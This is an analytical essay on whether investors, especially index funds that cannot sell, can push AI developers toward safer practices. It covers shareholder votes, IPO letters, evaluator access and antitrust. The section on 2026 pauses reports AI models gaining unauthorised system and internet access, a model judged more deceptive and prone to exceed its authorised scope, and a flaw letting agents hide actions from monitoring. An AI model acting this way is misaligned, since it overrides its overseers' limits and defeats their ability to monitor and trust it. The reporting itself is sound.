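The coalition's members managed $1.15 trillion between them but held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or about 0.05% of a company worth roughly $4.4 trillion. The most important supporter was Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's $2.3 trillion fund and announced before the meeting that it would vote for the proposal. If Norway's fund owned even 1% of Alphabet, its holding would be 20 times as large as the coalition's.

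Norway's decision is especially useful for comparing selling with staying. Seven months earlier, its parliament had suspended ethical exclusions, partly because the rules might have forced the fund to sell Alphabet over its work for Israel. The fund then voted for a report on the same kind of work. Such a vote is much milder than an exclusion with published reasons, but it kept the subject before Alphabet's board and brought the proposal wide attention.

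Nolan reports that the coalition did not expect to win but hoped the pressure would lead Alphabet to review its practices. The proposal could not pass if Larry Page and Sergey Brin both opposed it. If they hold 51% of the votes and turnout is full, a reported result of 20% would mean that about 41% of outside votes supported the proposal, and 25% would mean that a narrow majority of them did.

The proposal belongs with those on human rights and military use, but it overlaps with model safety because a developer that cannot see what its customers do with a model may not notice when the model causes serious harm. A report that answered Pinilla's questions would therefore also help people worried about the misuse of more powerful systems.

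### How the Big Three may have affected the result

At Apple and Netflix, which have no controlling holder, the Big Three's votes could have changed the result. Vanguard supported no environmental or social proposals in roughly the first half of 2024, and BlackRock supported 4% of them. If those figures include the AI proposals at Apple and Netflix, Vanguard voted against both, and BlackRock probably did too.

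Suppose that the Big Three cast 25% of the votes, their rough average at large companies, and that all three opposed both proposals.

| | Apple | Netflix |
|---|---|---|
| Reported support | 37.5% | 43.3% |
| Support among all other votes | 50% | 58% |
| Extra support needed for half the votes | 12.5 points | 6.7 points |
| Share of the Big Three's votes that would supply it | 50% | 27% |

On these assumptions, most other shareholders at Netflix supported the report, and one large index manager could have passed the proposal by changing its vote. If some of the Big Three voted for it, support among other shareholders would be lower.

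General voting records suggest a smaller difference between index and active funds. Heath and colleagues found that when ISS and management disagreed about disclosure, index funds were only 6.3 percentage points more likely than active funds to side with management. Most AI proposals ask for disclosure, and ISS supported six of the seven for which Cavé and colleagues have its recommendation, so boards and ISS usually disagreed about them. A 6.3-point gap on a quarter of the votes would change a result by about 1.6 points, too little to matter at Netflix or Apple.

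The more accurate estimate depends on whether active managers were also reluctant to support these requests. American funds have to publish their votes, so researchers could compare how index and active funds voted on the same AI proposal at the same meeting. The comparison should exclude the founders' votes but include Alphabet and Meta, because a fund's vote there still shows its preference even if it can't decide the result.

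Index managers can take a position on AI even though they can't sell. LGIM, the investment arm of the British firm Legal & General, manages a large amount of index money and has published what it expects of boards that oversee AI. Norway's fund has done the same. Companies can read these expectations before a shareholder files a proposal, so the expectations may influence companies that never face a vote.

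### What companies agreed to without a vote

Comcast, Disney and UnitedHealth agreed in 2024 to disclose more about their use of AI, and the investors withdrew their proposals. The withdrawn proposals were three of that year's 16 on AI, and three of the seven on AI use and ethical guidelines.

Disney and Apple both asked the SEC to let them leave the AFL-CIO's proposal off the ballot, arguing that it concerned ordinary business. The SEC refused because it thought the subject went beyond that. Apple then fought the proposal at its meeting, while Disney negotiated and gave way. Cavé and colleagues think it plausible that the companies that settled expected strong support for the proposals, because similar ones had done well elsewhere. This bargaining depends on a credible threat of a vote, and that threat has weakened since the SEC's staff stopped judging most requests to exclude proposals.

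UnitedHealth made the most detailed promise. In March 2024 the health insurer agreed to report on its ethical guidelines, limits and complaints procedures for AI. Its sustainability report in May included a section on responsible AI that described an independent assessment of its programme. An outside assessment is closer to a change in practice than a list of principles is, but UnitedHealth may have arranged it before it received the proposal.

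| Kind of result | Examples | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to disclose | Comcast, Disney | The company agreed to publish something |
| Published disclosure | UnitedHealth | Outsiders could read about its policies and oversight |
| Changed practice | Amazon's suspension of police use of facial recognition, 2020 | The company restricted a product, but shareholders may not have been the cause |

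Amazon stopped letting American police use its facial recognition software in June 2020, a year after the proposal to restrict government sales won 2% of the shareholder vote. Shareholders had kept drawing attention to the subject, but the decision came during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and two days after IBM announced its own withdrawal. Public anger and IBM's example are more likely explanations than the proposal.

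None of the three settlements in 2024 was with a company that trains the most advanced models. UnitedHealth and Comcast can describe how they use AI without revealing much that a competitor wants, but a frontier developer that described what its next model can do might give away commercially valuable information. The developer might therefore resist a similar request more strongly, even if its board agreed that investors should know about the risks.

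### Letters before Anthropic went public

Some investors tried to influence Anthropic before its shares were listed, when the company still needed their money and its voting rules were not yet final. In October 2026 Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who oversees the city's pension funds, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* (2026) reports that he asked the company to delay its listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. Amodei had recently called for the industry to slow down, and Levine argued that the same prudence should apply to the timing of the listing.

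Levine's funds were about to lose their choice over whether to invest in Anthropic. Only $7 million of their assets, which totaled about $330 billion, was exposed to the company. But the city tracks the Russell 3000 index, and a spokesperson for his office told AFP that its funds would "automatically become long-term investors" once Anthropic joined the index, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*.

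If the city's funds owned 0.1% of every company's tradable shares, Anthropic's public offering would give them about $94 million of its stock at the offer price. That would be 13 times their earlier exposure, but would carry less than 0.01% of the general votes. Sending a letter before the listing was therefore one of the city's few chances to influence the terms on which it would become an owner.

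Levine could not credibly threaten that the funds would stay away, because the index they track would soon require them to buy. Other investors were freer to refuse but showed little interest in doing so. The Business Times cites a Bloomberg report that investors ordered several times the number of shares on offer. At that level of demand, the company could have lost half its orders and still sold every share.

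Delaying the offering would have had a cost, though Anthropic could probably have afforded a short delay. It had $132 billion in cash and investments, more than enough to cover its commitments for the next year. But its total commitments were about $900 billion, so it could not have put off raising money indefinitely. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Levine's letter, and it went ahead with the offering five weeks later.

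SOC Investment Group asked Anthropic to delay its IPO because of safety concerns (*SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*). On 21 October it also asked three of the banks selling the shares, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, to postpone the offering. On 10 November it published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious.

SOC Investment Group presents its concerns about frontier developers as investment risks. It argues that weak governance and the difficulty of making an operating profit could reduce investors' long-term returns. It also notes that the developers acknowledge serious and perhaps existential risks to society, and it objects to shares with extra votes, compliant boards and limits on shareholders' right to sue. The banks had little reason to agree to delay an offering, since they earn their fees when it is completed.

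Larger investors had raised similar objections to SpaceX before it listed in June. According to the Miami Herald, officials from three of the four largest US public pension plans wrote to Elon Musk and two other executives to object to his control of the votes, his power to veto his own removal as chief executive, and a rule that sends shareholders' claims to private arbitration instead of court. They called the governance structure the most "management-favorable" that any company of that size had brought to the US market, but SpaceX still listed with Musk in control.

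These letters show that even very large pension plans had little effect on the terms of a popular offering. They might have had more influence if they had agreed on a minimum share of votes for outsiders and refused to buy if the company offered less.

OpenAI has not yet listed, and CNA reports that it expects to do so in 2027. In May 2026, ten state attorneys general, who are not investors, asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings carefully. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reports that they worried about business ties between OpenAI and companies in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested. They warned that state pension funds would probably become "forced buyers" once OpenAI's shares entered pooled funds. A request to the SEC can have binding results, unlike a shareholder's letter, because the SEC can require a company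 to correct or expand its prospectus before it sells shares. But the SEC's review covers what a company tells investors, so it could make OpenAI describe a safety risk more fully without making it reduce that risk.

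## Could shareholders who cannot sell change AI safety practices?

None of the 23 AI proposals that Cavé and colleagues reviewed asked a developer to test its models more carefully or to hold one back. An index manager that wanted safer AI could ask a developer to publish a safety framework and report whether it has followed it, to admit outside evaluators, to name who can stop a release, or to delay a particular model. Index managers' past campaigns worked best when the request was visible, cheap and suited to every company. The first three requests roughly fit that description, but a request to delay a model does not.

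### What each request would involve

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, so both already meet the first half of the first request. The second half matters more because a company can rewrite its own framework. Anthropic once committed to pausing training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

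A yearly report could list every such change, every release in which the company departed from its framework, and any unusual approvals. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that Anthropic sometimes justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its systems add little to the risks other companies' systems already pose. Its board and trust must then both approve the risk report. Telling shareholders each time this happens would place almost no burden on Anthropic.

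Outside evaluators can find problems that a company has missed. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. AI agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. If OpenAI lists its shares, shareholders could ask it to let the evaluators do this. They could also ask other developers for similar reviews. Developers may object that evaluators would see trade secrets, but auditors in other industries examine confidential information and publish only their conclusions.

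An evaluator may have little effect if the company can release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a proposal for compulsory testing by a US government body. The testers could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed a deadline.

The third request is for a company to name who can stop a release. Sharma reports that at Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. He recommends that companies also state what evidence triggers a pause, what must change before work restarts and who can override the pause. He says anyone who overrides it should record the reasons before the release. He also suggests that the finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves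 a launch, so that the board knows whether the company can afford to pause.

Shareholders would struggle to enforce such rules in court. To sue over the agreement that governs Anthropic's trust, outside investors must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and must keep them until the case ends. Holding that many votes would take about $62 billion of shares at the offer price. An index fund could easily meet the holding period, but its manager is unlikely to own 10% soon. If several managers combined their holdings to reach 10%, they would probably have to file the long disclosure form.

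| Request | Can outsiders check it? | Cost to the developer | Does it serve shareholder value? | Who could refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and report against it | Yes, but the company writes the report | Low | Probably, because investors learn about risks | The board or controlling founders |
| Admit outside evaluators | Partly, because the company decides what they see | Moderate | Probably, if they find flaws before an accident does | Executives, the board or controlling founders |
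| Name who can stop a release | Yes on paper, but rarely in practice | Very low until somebody uses the power | Probably | The board or controlling founders |
| Delay a model | Only if the company has announced its plans | Potentially very high | Unclear | Executives, the board or controlling founders |

Asking for outside evaluation looks like the best use of an index manager's limited influence. The requests that are easiest for a company to meet would not necessarily do the most for safety. A company can publish a good framework without changing how it works, whereas the review by METR and Redwood led OpenAI to fix real weaknesses.

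Even low-cost requests have won little support from the largest index managers. *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (2025) covers 15 AI proposals voted on at American companies between July 2023 and March 2025. On average, they won 30% of the independent vote. BlackRock supported one of the 15, and State Street and Vanguard supported none. Assuming these three managers cast about a quarter of the independent votes, the average would have been close to 55% if they had supported every proposal. Amundi, a French firm that also runs many index funds, supported all 15, so the three managers' inability to sell doesn't explain their votes.

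### Why a delay is the hardest case

The hardest entry in the table is whether a delay serves shareholder value. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. Suppose delaying a model by 90 days cost Anthropic a tenth of that, or about $1.7 billion. Most of this would be lost profit, because Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing power even when it doesn't use it. The company is worth roughly $1 trillion, so the delay would pay for itself if it made an accident that destroyed the company 0.17 percentage points less likely.

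But if customers moved to a rival during the delay and never came back, Anthropic might lose 10% of its value, or $100 billion. The delay would then be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of a fatal accident by at least ten percentage points. Outsiders cannot estimate the cost or the reduction in risk precisely enough to know whether it would be, and the company's own staff may not be able to either. An index manager would find it hard to defend a request for a delay to clients who bought the fund to match the market.

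Shareholder votes are also too slow to stop a particular release. Companies usually hold one shareholder meeting a year, and shareholders must submit proposals months in advance. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra. A shareholder could realistically ask only for a general rule, such as a promise to delay any model that fails certain tests. That is close to asking who can stop a release and on what evidence, and it has a better chance of success.

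### What a diversified owner could lose

According to the universal-owner argument, index funds' clients have a financial reason to want AI developers to be careful. Suppose a developer makes up 2% of an investor's portfolio, and skipping some safety tests would raise the developer's value by 1%, and so the portfolio's by 0.02%. If skipping the tests also added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an accident that cost the stock market 30% of its value, the portfolio's expected loss would be 0.03%. The diversified investor should therefore want the tests. A founder whose entire fortune was in the company would gain 1% and have an expected loss of at most 0.1%, so he would be better off skipping them.

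A diversified investor also loses less when a careful developer falls behind. If customers move to a rival in which the investor owns shares too, much of the profit stays in the portfolio. But the world may be no safer if that rival is careless, so the investor has reason to ask every developer to meet the same safety standard.

The calculation changes if the standard slows down the whole industry. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), about 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI. If a general slowdown lowered the value of those shares by 1%, the portfolio would lose 0.4%. To offset that loss, the slowdown would have to reduce the chance of the 30% crash by about 1.3 percentage points. An investor could therefore reasonably want each developer to test more carefully but oppose an industry-wide slowdown.

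The argument also provides no sensible way to value a catastrophe that killed most people, since no market would be left to measure the loss. A fund manager has the same reasons as anyone else to fear that outcome, but those reasons don't come from owning shares in many companies.

### Asking every rival for the same thing

Index managers who make requests of several rivals at once could face antitrust claims like those in the coal case. AI developers already worry that working together on safety could bring scrutiny from regulators, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). An article in the law and national security publication Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure, but is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

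American courts treat some agreements between competitors as automatically illegal, and judge others by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. An earlier article in Lawfare proposes that the authorities should promise to judge safety research done in good faith by the second, more lenient test. This would help developers that share research, but it might not protect investors who ask rivals to stop selling a product.

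An index manager would face less antitrust risk if it published one standard for reporting and outside evaluation and applied it to each developer separately. The developers could still compete on price, quality and release dates. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes four schemes for pausing when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities. They range from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal requirement to test and to pause. The legal requirement carries the least antitrust risk, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement.

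American law generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation, so a universal owner could ask the developers it owns to support such a law. Anthropic has already called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

A standard for listed American companies would not cover some important competitors. Index funds have no vote at OpenAI, and Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes Chinese developers as only months behind American ones. If the standard delayed careful companies by several months and a careless one overtook them, it could make the world less safe. This is a serious objection to long delays, but a much weaker one to outside evaluations that take a few weeks.

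The index manager would also have to distinguish a careful developer from one that only appears careful. Few of its stewardship staff are likely to know how to test an AI model. METR and Redwood found some weaknesses that even OpenAI had missed. The index manager could more easily check that the developer had given competent evaluators enough access, time and freedom to publish, and leave the technical judgement to them.

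### Whether the power to sell would help

Being able to sell would probably give an index manager little extra influence over a listed AI developer. Boycotts by a small share of investors barely change a company's cost of capital, and a company that has just raised a lot of money depends less on its share price. Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price within days of its listing. According to a Financial Times analysis summarised in the Indian newspaper Mint, the fall may not change management's priorities, because the company has about $250 billion to spend.

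Withholding new money looks more promising, because AI developers need so much of it. SpaceX raised $86 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic raised about $120 billion in November. This included $81.3 billion from the main offering, $12.2 billion from extra shares that its banks had an option to buy, and about $26 billion from a private sale to suppliers.

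Anthropic's commitments are much larger. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) reports that they run until 2045. The five largest computing deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the equipment, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $67 billion at an annual rate. Unless revenue keeps growing quickly, the company will have to raise money again.

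However, investors would have had to refuse in very large numbers to stop the November offering, because orders came to about six times the shares available, according to The Business Times. Real demand was probably lower, because investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order. Refusing now would have even less effect, since $250 billion would pay for the five largest deals for more than two years, even with no revenue. Investors who want to set conditions may have a better opportunity at OpenAI, which has not yet listed.

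Suppliers and lenders have more leverage than shareholders because they can write conditions into contracts, but some of those conditions make delay more expensive. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to the chip maker Broadcom. UA.News reports that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, that would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year. Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at a 15% discount, which would reduce other shareholders' stakes.

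Much of Anthropic's spending is also hard to cancel. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in a draft prospectus from September that, for about 80% of the $518 billion it then planned to spend, it either could not cancel or would have to pay whether or not it used the capacity.

Lenders could use the same kind of contract to encourage caution. For example, the interest rate could rise if a developer released a model before outside evaluators had finished their report. Lenders would want such a clause if they thought an accident was a bigger threat to repayment than a missed revenue target. Pension funds and insurers lend to companies as well as owning shares in them, so some universal owners could ask for this clause.

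### How OpenAI's investors won without votes

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. A non-profit controlled OpenAI. Its directors had no duty to increase investors' profits, and the investors could not vote them out. Yet Altman was back within five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes this to a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capital firms and OpenAI's own staff.

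Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and supplied its computing power. It offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them owned stakes in OpenAI that would lose much of their value if the company collapsed. If they had left, OpenAI could hardly have continued its work. The board therefore faced a threat of exit by staff, which differs from a threat by shareholders to sell because a company keeps its researchers and computers when a shareholder sells.

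The episode shows that legal control of a board may not be enough when staff and suppliers can leave. It does not prove that investors overrode a safety decision, because the directors did not say at the time that they had acted over one. TIME reports that Anthropic's investors and customers asked its chief lawyer that week whether the same thing could happen there, and he said it could not. Anthropic's founders have since gained firm control of shareholder votes, but its employees can still resign, and it buys computing power from companies that also invest in it.

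### What made developers pause in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed or stopped some of their work several times in 2026.

| Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | AI agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face, and early tests suggested that Astra had dangerous hacking abilities |
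| Anthropic paused some training environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work | Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and resumed on 1 October | A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations |

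OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the company's August pause, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the later restart. Neither mentions shareholders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incidents that led to the company's changes, and Axios reports that Anthropic wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments where it trains models.

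OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its work to users (The Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

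Shareholders seem to have played little direct part in these changes. The explanations all concern incidents and test results, each decision came soon after a specific problem, and New York City's comptroller did not write to Anthropic until October, after all four decisions. However, companies might not mention shareholder pressure even if it mattered, and both developers were preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had reason to avoid another embarrassing incident.

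The decisions also show that developers sometimes accept substantial expense and delay without a shareholder vote. OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

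Employees are a more plausible source of pressure than shareholders. They understand the models better than outside shareholders do, and companies cannot easily replace them. In July 2026, staff at AI companies signed a letter calling for tools that would help the world "pace" AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the signatories wanted to make a later pause possible, not to pause immediately. No public evidence shows that the letter caused any of the later pauses. Staff who own shares may also lose money from a delay, as many at OpenAI feared in 2023.

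### When shareholders want less caution

Giving outside shareholders more power could make AI developers less careful. An investor who bought Anthropic's shares for quick growth has good reason to object if the company gives up profit for its public purpose. The Business Times reports that finance professor Aswath Damodaran calls Anthropic's voting structure "deviously self-serving" and thinks its shares should sell at a much larger discount because of it.

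Anthropic's structure makes it hard for shareholders who cannot sell to force changes. Even after the founders' special share expires, outsiders would need 85% of all Class A shares to take back the board seats that the trust controls.

Governments can also push AI companies toward or away from safety. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it usually keeps for companies linked to hostile governments. A judge called the administration's action unlawful retaliation, though an appeals court later upheld a separate designation. The Business Times argues that control of the votes lets Anthropic's chief executive refuse the Pentagon's demands. Shareholders worried about losing government contracts might have told him to give in.

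Index funds' clients have less reason than most investors to push one AI developer to move faster, because they often also own its competitors. Index funds could therefore help a cautious board that other shareholders wanted to replace. Their managers would only have to vote for the existing directors, which they usually do anyway.

### What small investors could do

Some members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, have discussed using small shareholdings to press companies on AI safety. They argue that credibility matters more than the size of the holding, and that owning 100 shares instead of one makes little difference. A small investor who understands AI could raise a new concern, make a business case for addressing it and persuade larger shareholders to join in.

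A different proposal, known as mission hedging, is to buy shares in AI companies so that there is more money for safety work if AI advances quickly. It doesn't depend on changing how the companies behave. The usual objection is that it gives people who work on AI safety a financial interest in the success of the companies they worry about.

Small investors can still submit proposals under the current federal rule. Someone who buys about 25 Anthropic shares at the offer price when the company lists could submit one from November 2029, after holding them for three years. Someone with $25,000 of shares would need to wait only one year. The SEC may abolish the rule before then, and even if it doesn't, Anthropic's founders could defeat the proposal. A proposal at Microsoft or Amazon, where no founder controls the vote, would have a better chance.

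Small organisations already use this method on other subjects. In 2026, the non-profit As You Sow and others filed proposals asking technology companies how they would reconcile AI's demand for electricity with their climate commitments (Insurance Journal, 2026). SHARE's *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents responsible AI as financially important to investors. Index managers are more likely to accept that argument than an appeal to ethics, because they have a duty to protect their clients' returns.

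Critics doubt that the usual requests achieve anything. The Deccan Herald opinion article *Alphabet’s AI critics are asking the wrong questions* calls proposals at Alphabet "performative" because they let the company commission the reports itself. It argues that technology companies have long published polished reports that no outsider has audited. This criticism applies to requests for another report, but much less to requests for independent evaluators who are free to publish what they find.

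A second objection is that the same time and money could do more elsewhere, such as in research or work on legislation. Researchers have paid little attention to shareholder activism on AI, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Shareholder AI activism*, so there is little evidence to answer this objection. Safety specialists could spend less time and money by advising large shareholders instead of running their own campaigns. A pension fund or index manager already has the votes and access to the board, but it usually lacks someone who can tell it which tests a developer should have run.
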